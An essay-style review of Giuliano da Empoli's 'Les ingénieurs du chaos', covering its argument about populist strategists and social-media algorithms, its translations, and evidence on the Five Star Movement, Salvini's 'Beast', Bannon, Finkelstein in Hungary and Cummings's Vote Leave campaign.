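# Giuliano da Empoli's "Les ingénieurs du chaos" on algorithms, data and populist politics

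## The book, its argument and its editions

*Les ingénieurs du chaos* (2019), "The Engineers of Chaos", is a political essay by the Italian-Swiss writer Giuliano da Empoli. It is about the campaign strategists, ideologues and data specialists who work behind populist leaders, whom da Empoli calls the engineers of chaos. He argues that a few of them understood social networks before their opponents did and turned public anger into votes by operating the way the networks do. Populism here means politics that sets a single "people" against a corrupt "elite"; da Empoli also uses "national-populists" for its right-wing forms. JC Lattès published the book in Paris, and it has since appeared in Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and German.

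### The author

Da Empoli came to the subject from practical politics. He served as deputy mayor for culture in Florence and then as adviser to Matteo Renzi, the centre-left politician who became prime minister of Italy in February 2014. Gastineau (2026), in *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin*, describes how he followed Renzi to Rome, lost his place there to the populist wave and gave up politics. In 2016 he founded Volta, a think tank in Milan. A year later he published *La rabbia e l'algoritmo* ("Anger and the Algorithm"), whose title names both parts of the later book's thesis.

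So he is describing people who beat his side, which gives him a stake in the story. The Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo and the web consultant Gianroberto Casaleggio founded in 2009, and the League, Matteo Salvini's anti-immigration party, were rivals of Matteo Renzi, for whom he had worked. In the first chapter he counts Renzi's "innovative leadership" among the attempts to revive traditional politics that failed for good at the election of March 2018. But da Empoli also knows how political advisers think, and in a 2025 interview with Prospect, *Meet the 21st century’s apex predators*, he credits his years in Italian politics with giving him a head start in understanding the present.

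### The argument

Da Empoli (2020) begins the introduction to *Los ingenieros del caos*, the Spanish edition, with Goethe, who was living in Rome under a false name when he heard an uproar in the street on 19 February 1787. Carnival had begun. Young men wore women's dresses, coachmen dressed as lords and lords as coachmen, and people pelted clergymen with bits of chalk and clay. Hundreds of Pulcinellas, the clowns of Neapolitan comedy, elected a king and paraded him up the Corso in a little cart. Goethe called carnival a feast that the people give themselves. He also noticed that the fights could turn serious and that nobody paid much attention to the accidents.

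Carnival used to turn the social order upside down for a few days a year. Da Empoli argues that it has now moved from the margins to the centre of politics, and his main example is the Italian government that took office on 1 June 2018. As he tells it, the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, was an unknown professor whose online CV listed universities that had no record of him. Luigi Di Maio, a deputy prime minister, had worked as a steward at the football stadium in Naples. One junior minister believed that airliners spray chemicals on the population, and another doubted the moon landings. In his account, things that would once have ended a career now recommend a politician, because voters take inexperience as proof that a leader does not belong to the corrupt circle, incompetence as proof of authenticity, and false news as a sign of a free mind.

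The carnival image also explains why the opposition does so badly. Everyone takes part in a carnival, so fact-checkers and disapproving liberals come across as killjoys. Internet trolls are the new Pulcinellas, with anonymity as their mask. Da Empoli stresses this festive side of populism, which he thinks its critics overlook. He argues that ridicule brings down authority faster than argument does, and that people enjoy it.

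Goethe's carnival was a feast that the people gave themselves, but da Empoli goes on to write that the hard work of dozens of spin doctors, ideologues and scientists lies behind the populist version. This leaves it unclear whether the populist carnival is a popular feast or a staged one.

His answer is that it takes two ingredients, neither of them irrational. One is the anger of parts of the working class, which has real social and economic causes. The other is a powerful communication machine, which companies designed for commercial ends and which has become the chief tool of anyone who wants to multiply chaos. He has held this view since. "The formula is rage plus the algorithm," he says in The Irish Times' 2025 interview *Giuliano da Empoli on ‘predatory’ big tech and Trump*, adding that without the algorithmic boost "we'd be looking at something quite different".

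The machine runs on engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments, shares and time that a platform measures and tries to increase. The platform's software shows each user whatever will bring them back a little more often and keep them a little longer. Algorithmic amplification occurs when such a ranking system shows some content to more people than a plain chronological feed would. According to da Empoli, negative emotions produce the most engagement, which explains the success of false news and conspiracy theories. He states this as a fact in the introduction, but whether the research supports him is a separate question.

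On a platform of this kind, a recipe and a libel compete for likes on the same terms. Da Empoli's central argument is that the engineers of chaos brought this indifference to content into politics. They will push a leader towards any position, "reasonable or absurd, realistic or intergalactic", provided it captures voters' hopes and, above all, their fears. What the platforms call engagement becomes instant support in politics. Just as the platforms do away with editors and other intermediaries, the new propaganda does away with parties and experts, which is why he thinks it is populist by nature.

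Da Empoli uses the word "algorithm" loosely in these pages. Facebook's algorithm is software, while the strategists' "algorithm" is mostly a figure of speech for their rule of taking up whatever draws people in, whether or not it fits with what they said last week. A reader who confuses the two will think that computers chose the policies. Da Empoli comes close to saying so only about the Five Star Movement, which he calls a party-algorithm with no ideology, based entirely on collecting voters' data and satisfying their demands.

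Contradictory promises would ruin an ordinary campaign, since voters who heard one promise eventually meet voters who heard the opposite. Microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups chosen from data about them, makes this less likely. Da Empoli's example is Harris Media, an American digital agency that worked for the German far-right party AfD and aimed online advertisements about security at mothers and advertisements about unemployment at workers. With such tools, a campaign can anger many small groups separately and combine them, without their knowing it, into a majority without moving towards the centre. The groups need to share only an enemy. Hence, in his account, the contest between left and right gives way to one between "people" and "elites", in which populists collect the votes of everyone who is angry, not only those of the far right.

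Da Empoli argues that politicians' lies can serve as a test of loyalty as well as a way to mislead people. He takes this idea from Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of the American far-right blogger Curtis Yarvin. Moldbug wrote that believing something absurd shows which side a person is on, whereas anyone can believe the truth. He compared such a belief to a uniform, and wrote that whoever has a uniform has an army. On this view, correcting a lie backfires, because repeating a claim shows more loyalty the more thoroughly it has been refuted. This contradicts the usual view that exposing a lie hurts the politician who told it.

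This argument is clever, but it is the most weakly supported step in the introduction. Da Empoli backs it with one aphorism and no evidence about what any leader's followers believe. He also shifts to a different idea, that supporters accept the whole message because it matches their experience, without weighing each fact. Someone who repeats an absurdity to show loyalty may half know that it is absurd, while someone who finds the overall story true is not signalling anything and might change their mind if a rival told a better one. Da Empoli seems to hold both views, although they call for different remedies.

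Da Empoli says he chose to write about the machine rather than the anger, without denying the real causes of discontent, and that the engineers' actions "do not explain everything", far from it. A few pages earlier, however, he wrote that the populist leaders would never have come to power without these people. The two statements are compatible, since the engineers could have been necessary without being the only cause. But to establish the earlier claim for Trump or Brexit, one would have to show that enough votes would have gone the other way without the strategists, and da Empoli does not attempt this in the introduction. He is on firmer ground when he says that they were the first to exploit a change already under way and that they used it to move from the fringes to the centre, and much of the book needs only this weaker claim.

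Six chapters develop the portraits. In "The Silicon Valley of populism", da Empoli meets Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, in a Roman hotel suite and presents Italy as the laboratory where others come to learn. "The Netflix of politics" is about Casaleggio and the Five Star Movement. "Waldo conquers the planet" is named after an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a computer-generated blue bear mocks the guests on a talk show. In a text for the journal *Nueva Sociedad*, da Empoli notes that Channel 4 broadcast the episode on the day the Five Star Movement first stood in a general election and took 25% of the vote. "Troll in chief" covers Trump's online supporters, "The odd couple in Budapest" covers the New York consultant Arthur Finkelstein and his client Viktor Orbán, and "The physicists" covers Dominic Cummings and the Brexit campaign. The conclusion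 is titled "The age of quantum politics".

### Editions and translations

The JC Lattès original has 203 pages and no subtitle. Most foreign publishers added one, and their choices show how each saw the book. The Italian edition, *Ingegneri del caos*, is subtitled "Theory and technique of the Populist International", a play on the Communist International. The Brazilian subtitle is blunter, and França and Muneiro (2020), who reviewed the book for the journal *Rizoma*, give it as "how fake news, conspiracy theories and algorithms are being used to spread hatred and fear and influence elections". Arnaldo Bloch translated the Brazilian edition, which Vestígio published in São Paulo in 2019. Barili and Campos (2022), in *The quantum politics of the chaos engineers, by Giuliano da Empoli*, cite a third Vestígio edition also dated 2019, so either the book sold very quickly or the publisher kept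 the old date on its reprints.

Anaya Multimedia published Nicolás Boullosa's Spanish translation in Madrid in 2020. It contains one slip, in a sentence central to the thesis. The French presents the leaders' "incompetence" as a guarantee of their authenticity, but Boullosa writes "inexperience" for the second time in a row.

The German edition differs most from the others. Blessing published da Empoli's *Ingenieure des Chaos* (2020) on 13 April that year, in Alexandra Hölscher's translation, with a notice that author and publisher had updated and enlarged the text. It has an extra eight-page chapter, "The AfD and social media". The introduction adds an account of a stunt by the far-right Identitarian movement, whose activists draped a giant burka over the Maria Theresa monument in Vienna in November 2016, and a passage on Brittany Kaiser, who left the data firm Cambridge Analytica and campaigned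 against its methods. Da Empoli also strengthens his "never" by going country by country, writing that without the engineers there would be no populists in power in Italy, no Brexit and no Trump in the White House.

Blessing's packaging goes further. The subtitle translates as "How smart social media experts help the right-wing populists and manipulate our democracy", and the blurb urges people to read the book if they want to protect themselves "against manipulation from the right". It lists only right-wing politicians: Trump, Orbán, Marine Le Pen, Salvini and the AfD's Björn Höcke. Anyone who buys the book on that promise will be surprised. Da Empoli finds Salvini the most conspicuous figure in Italy but the Five Star Movement the more interesting case, because it belongs to neither side. It governed with the League and then, on a pro-European programme, with the centre-left. The German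 text keeps his remark that the populists win over all the alarmed and frightened, not only right-wing radicals. "Manipulate" also fits poorly, because da Empoli says the anger has real causes and wants readers to understand the wave before they condemn it. The blurb describes the methods correctly (emotion, attention at any price, measured breaches of taboo) but leaves out the anger, which is half of his explanation.

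Gallimard reissued the book in its pocket series Folio actuel. This edition, da Empoli's *Les ingénieurs du chaos* (2023), has 227 pages and a new afterword by the author. Its blurb replaces Boris Johnson with Jair Bolsonaro beside Trump and Salvini, and "fake news" with "conspiracy theories". In Spain, Anaya's revised fifth reprint of June 2025 includes a twelve-page epilogue, translated by Claudia Valdés-Miranda Cros. The epilogue is more likely a translation of the 2023 French afterword than a reply to Trump's second victory, since it already appears on a contents page with a typesetter's stamp of 2 October 2024, a month before the election. Feltrinelli published the Italian paperback, da Empoli's *Ingegneri del caos* (2025), on 7 March 2025. Its blurb opens in "the new world of Donald Trump" and ends by offering "some ways out", which the earlier Italian blurb lacked.

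*Les ingénieurs du chaos* appears to have no English edition. English-speaking readers know da Empoli from *The Wizard of the Kremlin*, his novel about a Kremlin adviser, and from his next non-fiction book, which continues the story from where *Les ingénieurs du chaos* ends.

### From the strategists to the owners

That book is *L'Heure des prédateurs*, which Gallimard (2025) published in April and which soon sold 190,000 copies. Pushkin Press published the English version, da Empoli's *The Hour of the Predator* (2025), in October; the translator is Sam Taylor, according to The Spectator's *The new power players running the world* (2025). The 2019 book was about strategists who had learned to use the platforms, and the new one is about the men who own them. Da Empoli compares elected politicians to the Aztec rulers who let in the conquistadors, and describes a closed meeting in Lisbon in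 2023 at which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind explained a future with artificial intelligence to an increasingly uncomfortable audience of statesmen. AI, he writes, has escaped regulation and is in the hands of companies that behave like states; he told Prospect that the technology owners' power is "pure sovereignty". In his view, these owners get on with autocrats because neither group wants rules. He told The Irish Times that chaos was once the insurgent's method and is now used by the people in power. If he is right, the strategists of the earlier book look like early users of a technology that others controlled. He has since returned to fiction with *Le Fondateur* ("The Founder"), and Santeff (2026), in *Giuliano da Empoli*, asks whether anyone can make a novel out of post-humans.

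## Casaleggio, the Five Star Movement and Salvini's social-media operation

Da Empoli calls Italy the "Silicon Valley of populism" and begins the story of how it became so with the bribery trials of 1992 to 1994, long before social media. By his account, half the governing parties' members of parliament came under investigation, some leaders went to prison, others fled abroad, and the Christian Democrats and the Socialists collapsed. He regards the trials themselves as populist because they set humble judges against corrupt elites.

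Italians then spent 25 years looking for someone other than a career politician to govern them. The left backed the magistrates and then, in 1993, a cabinet of academics and officials under Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, a former governor of the Bank of Italy. Silvio Berlusconi argued that businessmen should run the country. After Berlusconi fell in 2011, the economist Mario Monti tried a "government of the competent". In March 2018 about a third of voters chose the Five Star Movement and 17% the League. The two parties formed the government that the book portrays in its opening carnival.

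Steve Bannon, who was coming to Rome at least once a month, admired the alliance between the left-wing and right-wing populists of Five Star and the League. Da Empoli is more interested in who built Five Star, the larger partner. He argues that politicians elsewhere hire technicians, but in Italy the technicians founded the party themselves, picked the candidates who best fitted their vision and ended up in control of the government. Five Star also made it possible for Salvini to enter government. Parties like the League exist across Europe, some with larger vote shares, but they usually stay in opposition because no other party will govern with them.

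### How Casaleggio built the party

Gianroberto Casaleggio left the web company Webegg in 2003 and founded Casaleggio Associati with four colleagues a year later. The Italian magazine Doppiozero links the move to a report by Webegg and a public agency, which concluded that online government was twenty years away, apparently longer than Casaleggio wanted to wait. The new firm's clients later included Antonio Di Pietro, a politician who had been the best-known magistrate of the bribery trials.

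In April 2004 Casaleggio went to Beppe Grillo's dressing room after a show in Livorno, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Neither man was an obvious founder of an internet party. Grillo had smashed a computer on stage with a red axe in 2000, shouting "I hate you". When a woman who knew Casaleggio well reminded him that he had never taken the slightest interest in politics, he laughed and did not explain. According to da Empoli, Casaleggio approached Grillo because he saw that voters were not ready for a purely digital party and that it needed a comedian as its flesh-and-blood "avatar".

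Casaleggio's firm ran Grillo's blog, which opened in January 2005. According to the WIRED feature *What Happens When Techno-Utopians Actually Run a Country*, the blog's fans formed local "Friends of Grillo" groups through Meetup.com and united as the Five Star Movement in 2009. The blog also gave Casaleggio data about his supporters. A Guardian passage quoted on the blog Read Write Respond describes him as far ahead of other parties in using such data to shape the movement's messages. With one well-made post, he could strengthen one side of an internal debate and weaken the other.

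After Gianroberto died in April 2016, his son Davide took over and inherited a stake in the company that controlled the blog's servers. Da Empoli (2024), in *Waldo a la conquista del planeta*, describes a screen behind Davide's Milan office that measured the popularity of each item on the movement's sites in real time. Staff developed whatever people liked into viral campaigns and political initiatives, whether it was progressive or reactionary, true or false, and dropped the rest.

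This scene is central to the "party as algorithm" claim, but da Empoli gives no source for it. Souza, in *O novo jogo democrático populista*, complains that most of the information in da Empoli's book has no reference. Even if the screen was as da Empoli describes it, newspapers have similar ones. To show that the numbers decided policy, da Empoli would need to name a position that the party adopted or abandoned because of them, and he names none.

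The Five Star Movement chose its candidates by online vote. Luigi Di Maio won his place on the party's list with 189 votes, entered parliament in 2013 and became deputy prime minister five years later. Paola Nugnes, an activist from Naples, learned she was a senator when journalists asked her how it felt. People who enter parliament this way have no following of their own and owe their seats to the party's name, which makes them easier to control from the centre.

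To explain the theory behind the Five Star Movement, da Empoli turns to a passage about ants by Davide Casaleggio, quoted in Ford's (2025) review, *Populismo algorítmico y la arquitectura del caos*. Each ant follows a few rules and reacts to its surroundings and to the ants it meets, which produces a highly organised colony with no central command. An observer who learns the rules, for instance that ants change jobs after meeting enough others doing the same work, can understand the system and perhaps modify it. Casaleggio sets three conditions: the participants must be numerous, meet by chance, and not know how the whole system works. If the ants knew, he explains, they would all want the best and least tiring positions. Da Empoli admits that this may look like a caricature but insists that Five Star rests on exactly these principles.

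Only the condition about numbers clearly fits. Members of the Meetup groups lived in the same towns and campaigned together, so they did not meet by chance. They also knew about the system, since Italian newspapers wrote constantly about Casaleggio's power. A passage about ants is weak evidence of how anyone ran a party, though it does suggest that its author was comfortable with only the person outside the colony seeing the whole.

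From 2013 the centrally controlled blog named a "journalist of the day", a reporter who had criticised the movement, and a flood of insults and threats followed. Ford recounts that from 2015 Reporters Without Borders listed Five Star among the main factors limiting press freedom in Italy.

Da Empoli writes that Five Star became the most-voted party in February 2013, with 25%, but that is true only of votes cast inside Italy. With the votes of Italians abroad included, the Democratic Party finished ahead, as Obsolete Capitalism's *Nascita del populismo digitale* records. Much of Five Star's campaign took place offline. *Fine di un sogno*, a disenchanted essay by a philosopher once close to the movement (Becchi, 2015), praises the "Tsunami Tour" of rallies that Casaleggio organised, which ended with a vast crowd in Rome's Piazza San Giovanni. Becchi thought he was seeing the birth of a new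 community. *Les ingénieurs du chaos* gives little sense of how much its model digital party owed to a comedian's speeches in town squares.

### Who decided

Da Empoli says that Five Star had no ideology and followed its audience, but also that a few people at the centre tightly controlled it. These claims seem to conflict, though they could both be true if the leaders controlled the organisation but let the audience choose the policies. Cases where leaders and members disagreed would show whether this was so.

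In January 2014 about 25,000 Five Star members voted online on whether to abolish the crime of illegal immigration. Grillo and Casaleggio had attacked their own senators for proposing this, arguing that the party would have won hardly any votes with such a policy. This is how da Empoli says the leaders reason. But the members backed abolition by roughly 16,000 to 9,000, and the senators followed the members' decision.

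In Genoa, by contrast, local members chose Marika Cassimatis as their candidate for mayor in March 2017, but Grillo annulled the result, asked members to trust him, and put the runner-up to a national vote. By then the party held its votes on Rousseau, a platform launched in 2016 and run by an association under Davide Casaleggio. Members could use it to choose candidates, comment on bills and approve major decisions. In May 2018, 94% of those voting approved the coalition with the League, and in September 2019, 79% approved one with the Democratic Party. To da Empoli, such a reversal is to be expected from a party without content. But the leaders negotiated both agreements before asking members, and in 2019 they had a conventional reason to change partners, because Salvini had brought down the government and expected to win an early election.

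Scholars mostly found that the Five Star Movement was run by a boss, rather than by an algorithm as da Empoli suggests. Miconi concluded that the founder ruled directly through his blog, allowing little discussion, and saw this as a very traditional kind of charismatic authority, now spread through a network. A study by Ceri and Veltri, reviewed in Doppiozero, contrasts the slogan "one counts as one" with the reality of a "personal", or rather owner-run, party. The sociologist Paolo Gerbaudo, quoted in Labour Affairs' *FARAGE and M5S* (2019), said members of such parties get "basically a window-dressing of participation".

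After hackers broke into Rousseau in August 2017, Italy's data protection authority investigated the platform, and in April 2019 it fined the Rousseau association €50,000. It found that the platform could not guarantee that votes were secret or genuine, because a few administrators shared accounts with very wide powers and could have altered or deleted votes unnoticed. It did not find that anyone had done so. The findings support da Empoli's account of central control, but they weaken his claim that the party tracked its supporters' wishes precisely, since even the people running Rousseau could not prove that a count was right.

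The claim that the movement had "no ideology" is also too strong. The five stars stood for public water, sustainable transport, sustainable development, internet access and the environment, and in government the party introduced the "citizens' income" it had promised. In *The Web will kill them all*, Natale and Ballatore (2014) found a digital utopia in Grillo's and Casaleggio's books and the blog's articles, with the web as the force that would revolutionise Italian society. That is a belief about how people should govern themselves, though it includes little about policies such as taxation.

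### Broadband and the Five Star vote

There is good evidence on the separate question of whether the internet helped Five Star at all. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) used data on Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013. Simply comparing towns with fast and slow connections would be misleading, because richer or younger towns may get broadband first and also vote differently. The study therefore used differences in the cost of bringing broadband to each town, which depended on the town's position in a telephone network laid out long before Grillo entered politics.

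Up to 2008, broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections. In their 2013 working paper, Campante and colleagues traced the fall to ideologically extreme voters who stayed at home. Over the same years, broadband was associated with more political activity of other kinds, including local protest groups that formed online. After 2008, when those groups came together behind the Five Star list, the loss of turnout essentially reversed. Campante and colleagues attribute the reversal to new political entrepreneurs who used the internet to reach disenchanted people who had stopped voting.

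This is close to da Empoli's more modest thesis, that the engineers were the first to exploit a change already under way. It gives less support to his bolder one. The study measures access to broadband, not Casaleggio's use of data, and it stops in 2013, so it cannot explain the movement's third of the vote in 2018. The local groups also came before the party. In da Empoli's account, a consultant invents a party and finds a frontman for it, whereas the broadband study describes grassroots protest that was already spreading when Grillo and Casaleggio brought it together.

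### The British copy

Nigel Farage went to Milan in January 2015 to meet Gianroberto Casaleggio. Farage's adviser Raheem Kassam had never heard of Casaleggio and looked him up on his phone, according to The Guardian's *Building the Brexit party* (2019). Later that year Farage said that if he were starting his old party, UKIP, again, he would follow Grillo's model instead of spending twenty years holding meetings in every village.

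Da Empoli emphasises the success of the Brexit Party, which Farage and the businessman Arron Banks built in two months and which won the 2019 European elections in Great Britain with 32%. Banks called it an exact copy of Five Star, with "almost a dictatorship" at its centre to keep cranks from taking over. Gerbaudo (2019), in *Where democracy goes to die*, doubted that it was a party at all, since Farage's team had registered it as a company and Farage kept full control. The Brexit Party thus copied Five Star's tight central structure but not its supposed indifference to content, because it had one fixed aim, stated in its name.

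### Salvini and the "Beast"

Salvini's League, founded to defend the north of Italy against Rome, was a much older party than the Five Star Movement, and its social-media operation served a politician in the usual way. Da Empoli writes that from late 2014 the staff of the operation, which they called "the Beast", analysed Salvini's accounts to learn which posts drew the most activity and what sort of people responded, and turned the results into slogans and campaigns.

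Luca Morisi ran Salvini's social-media operation and nicknamed him "the Captain". Morisi had a doctorate in philosophy and had taught "philosophical computing" at the University of Verona for ten years. To explain his method, he compared Salvini's Facebook page with a restaurant's. A tourist who enjoys a meal may like the restaurant's page but will rarely return to it, whereas Salvini's followers had to come back constantly. Conflict helped bring them back, and Morisi thought Salvini thrived on it.

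For the 2018 election the team launched "Vinci Salvini" ("Win Salvini"), an online game in which people earned points for producing pro-League content and could win a meeting with Salvini. In 2014 it had invited supporters to "become Salvini's spokesperson" by letting their Twitter accounts repost his messages automatically. Tens of thousands joined, many of them new to the internet. When the League was accused of running fake profiles, Morisi replied that these were real people who had agreed to take part.

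The people whose accounts reposted the messages were real, but they had not read each one and chosen to share it. Automatic reposts make a slogan look popular whether or not anyone likes it, so staff who choose slogans by popularity are partly measuring reposts they arranged themselves. Morisi said support later grew so strong that the scheme was no longer necessary.

Morisi also supplied the engagement figures. Salvini had 3.3 million likes on Facebook, against 2.5 million for Angela Merkel and 2.3 million for Emmanuel Macron. Trump had 22 million, but Morisi put Salvini ahead on engagement, with 2.6 million clicks a week to Trump's 1.5 million. By these figures, the average Salvini follower was more than ten times as active as the average Trump follower. The gap shows how devoted Salvini's audience was, but gives little indication of how many Italians would vote for him.

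The League's vote share changed far more than its social-media methods did. It doubled to 34% at the European elections of May 2019, after a year in which Salvini was interior minister and on the news every night. It fell below 9% at the September 2022 election, which Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy won. Morisi had resigned a year earlier, but the League had been sliding in the polls since Salvini left office in 2019. Da Empoli remarks that governing with Five Star gave Salvini his visibility, and this explains the League's rise better than the Beast does.

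### The technicians lose their party

In February 2021 Five Star joined the League and the Democratic Party in Mario Draghi's government of national unity. It was Five Star's third set of partners in one parliament. This fits da Empoli's description of a platform that anyone could use to reach power, although what happened next to the people who had built it does not.

That spring Davide Casaleggio and the party fell out over money that its members of parliament had stopped paying to Rousseau. The association broke away in April but kept the membership data, which the party needed to hold a vote. In June the data protection authority ordered the association to hand the data over, and Casaleggio left the movement. In August the party's members voted on another platform and elected Giuseppe Conte as leader. Five Star survived the loss of its technicians, which counts against da Empoli's suggestion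 in his introduction that it was a data company that also ran candidates.

The party shrank to about 15% of the vote in the 2022 election, and Conte, the previously unknown professor whose CV da Empoli had mocked in 2019, moved it to the left. Di Maio had left the party by then, and he lost his seat. Grillo kept the title of "guarantor", with a veto over the rules, until members abolished the post in November 2024. He demanded a second vote, but Conte won that too.

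## Bannon, Finkelstein and Cummings

Steve Bannon, Arthur Finkelstein and Dominic Cummings worked for politicians who already had a following or a cause, so their share of the success is harder to judge than that of Gianroberto Casaleggio, who founded the party he ran.

### Bannon and the trolls

Bannon came from a working-class family and went on to Harvard Business School, Goldman Sachs and Hollywood. In da Empoli's account, he collected grievances at every stage. When Andrew Breitbart died in 2012, Bannon took over his website, Breitbart News, and adopted his maxim that "politics is downstream from culture". If a movement changes what people joke about and feel free to say, votes should follow. So Bannon opened a Breitbart office in Texas to report on illegal immigration, funded think tanks that looked for damaging material on the Clintons, and mobilised bloggers and trolls to set the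 tone on social networks.

Da Empoli uses Milo Yiannopoulos, a British blogger who wrote for Breitbart, to show how transgression moved from the left to the right. Yiannopoulos broke the left's taboos, as protesters in the 1960s had broken those of a conservative society, and made it look like fun. His audience came partly from video games. In *Devil's Bargain* (2017), the journalist Joshua Green recounts that Bannon had once worked for a Hong Kong company selling virtual goods to players, and had noticed how many angry young men organised themselves on gaming forums. Bannon told Green that Yiannopoulos could reach these men, who would arrive through Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the games industry, and move on to politics and Trump.

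There is decent evidence that Breitbart mattered. Yochai Benkler and colleagues analysed 1.25 million stories published online between April 2015 and the election of November 2016. They found Breitbart at the centre of a separate right-wing network, whose preoccupation with immigration spread into the mainstream press. Links and shares can show who set the agenda, but they don't show how many gamers voted. Taboo-breaking also had limits on the right, and Yiannopoulos left Breitbart in February 2017 over remarks about sex between men and teenage boys.

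### Cambridge Analytica

Bannon also helped to launch Cambridge Analytica, an offshoot of the British firm SCL. Christopher Wylie, later the main whistleblower, told the UK Parliament that the company did not yet exist when he joined SCL in June 2013. Cambridge Analytica proposed to tailor advertisements to voters' personalities, for example by sending anxious voters a different advertisement from sociable ones. A few hundred thousand Facebook users took a quiz, and the app behind it also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in all. The company matched these profiles with voter records and estimated each person's traits.

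Da Empoli treats the firm as a model of data-driven power, but he is more careful than many writers of the time about what it did for Trump. In the "Waldo" chapter, he mentions its psychometric techniques but puts more weight on the technicians Facebook lent to the Trump campaign, an offer Hillary Clinton's team had refused.

Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner and data protection regulator, finished her investigation in October 2020. She reported to Parliament that SCL had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Her investigators had 700 terabytes of seized material, which showed that some SCL staff doubted the accuracy of the models and worried about how the firm was advertising them. She found no involvement in Brexit beyond some early enquiries about data held by UKIP, Nigel Farage's party. Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, had told the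 House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that no company in his group had worked on the referendum. Denham's finding largely supports his denial, which few people believed, though it does not excuse the way the firm got its data.

Targeting by personality has some basis in evidence. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) reached 3.5 million people with Facebook advertisements and found that matching an advert to a user's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. However, very few of the people who saw the adverts bought anything, and winning a vote is harder than selling products such as the cosmetics and crossword app in the study.

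### The nationalist international

Trump dismissed Bannon in 2017, and da Empoli thinks Bannon had brought it on himself by telling the press ideas that an adviser should share with his leader in private. Bannon then wanted to build an organisation for populists everywhere. He said he got the idea when Marine Le Pen invited him to her party's congress in Lille. He asked her what he should say, and she answered, "Say that we are not alone." His model was the foundation of George Soros, the Hungarian-born financier of liberal causes, whom he called evil but brilliant.

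The book reports that Bannon's plan went badly. Most of the parties let him down, and the Italian state evicted him from the thirteenth-century monastery where he had meant to train "gladiators". Da Empoli argues that the idea survived Bannon's failure, and cites the joint rally that anti-EU parties held in Milan before the 2019 European elections. He also borrows the historian Anne Applebaum's remark that Austrian and Italian nationalists who cannot agree on where their border lies can still share a dislike of gay marriage and African taxi drivers.

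Later events have supported da Empoli's judgement. In 2024 Viktor Orbán and allies from Austria and the Czech Republic founded Patriots for Europe without Bannon. Le Pen's party and the League joined, and it became the third-largest group in the European Parliament. Giorgia Meloni's party and the AfD sit in two other groups, so the nationalists still do not have a single international alliance.

### Finkelstein in Budapest

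Finkelstein, a gay Jewish New Yorker who had worked for Republicans since the Nixon era, became the most effective adviser to Orbán, who presents himself as the defender of Christian and traditional values. According to Ford, Finkelstein tried to destroy the opponent rather than win people over to a programme. He believed that in politics whatever people perceive as true is true, and that a politician should start with accurate statements so that the audience will later accept false ones out of habit.

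Da Empoli takes his image of anger as fuel from a lecture Finkelstein gave in Prague on 16 May 2011. Finkelstein said he travelled a great deal and saw anger everywhere. In Hungary, the far-right party Jobbik had won 17% of the vote by blaming the Roma, while angry Americans blamed Mexicans and Muslims. He predicted that people would demand stronger men to stop "those people", whoever they were. Politicians would talk about the economy, he said, but the real subject would be anger, which he described as a great source of energy building up all over the world.

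Hannes Grassegger's *The Unbelievable Story of the Plot Against George Soros* (2019) describes how Finkelstein used negative campaigning against Soros in Hungary, drawing largely on interviews with his business partner, George Birnbaum. The two men began advising Orbán in 2008, and his party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in 2010. The opposition had collapsed, so Finkelstein needed a new target, and Soros suited the role. He was rich, lived abroad and funded organisations that criticised the government. Because he would never stand for election, he could not answer as a candidate or disappear after a defeat. He had also once paid for Orbán to study at Oxford. In 2017 the government put up posters across the country with a picture of Soros grinning and a slogan telling Hungarians not to let him have the last laugh. People scrawled antisemitic insults on some of them. Birnbaum denied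 that he and Finkelstein had meant to appeal to antisemitism, but they had chosen a Jewish financier as the hidden enemy of the nation, and the result was easy to foresee.

Almost none of this needed an algorithm. Finkelstein found his targets with opinion polls. The government reached voters with posters, television and "national consultations", questionnaires full of leading questions that it posted to millions of people. In 2015 it put up billboards that told migrants not to take Hungarians' jobs but were written in Hungarian, which few migrants could read. Election observers from the OSCE, the European security organisation, concluded in 2018 that state and ruling-party resources overlapped so much that the contest was unequal.

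Da Empoli could fairly reply that Finkelstein worked on the same principle as the platforms, measuring what stirs people and then giving them more of it, but that would mean the platforms are not essential. Da Empoli's formula is rage plus the algorithm, yet Hungary had everything from an invented enemy to a supermajority with tools that a consultant of the 1970s would have recognised.

The method did not always work. In October 2016, after a huge poster campaign, 98% of valid votes in a referendum rejected the EU's refugee quotas, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Orbán campaigned against foreign enemies again before the April 2026 parliamentary election, which he lost to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Magyar had built much of his following on Facebook because Orbán's allies controlled most of the older media.

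### Cummings and the physicists

Cummings ran Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union in the June 2016 referendum. Da Empoli quotes his advice to hire physicists instead of communicators, and writes that physicists helped him win over millions of undecided voters whose existence his opponents had not suspected.

In *How the Brexit referendum was won*, Cummings writes that everyone urged him to pay an agency for posters. He reasoned that an advert works best just before people decide, so under a plan code-named "Waterloo" he put about 98% of the marketing money into digital advertising, ran experiments to see which adverts worked, and held most of the budget back for the last days.

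The physicists remain obscure. The Guardian's *Vote Leave donations* (2017) could not identify them, and noted that the campaign's spending returns did not list them. The New Statesman (2016) was unimpressed by what Cummings had revealed. In its reading, his team used polls to predict how likely each voter was to choose Leave and checked the predictions by canvassing door to door, which the Remain campaign and the main parties were doing too. Cummings complains that Remain had far better data, including the records of several parties, while Vote Leave could not afford standard commercial datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that its opponents did not know these voters existed.

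Cummings is also more sceptical than da Empoli suggests. He warns that people often win campaigns for reasons they never understand. He rejects any single cause and starts from three crises, over immigration, the banks and the euro, which made the contest winnable. He then names several things the margin depended on, each supposedly worth about 600,000 votes, including Boris Johnson keeping Farage off television and the leading politicians finally agreeing to repeat the campaign's chosen message. If each of these was decisive, the physicists' work was at most one of many necessary factors.

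### Foxes, polar bears and quantum politics

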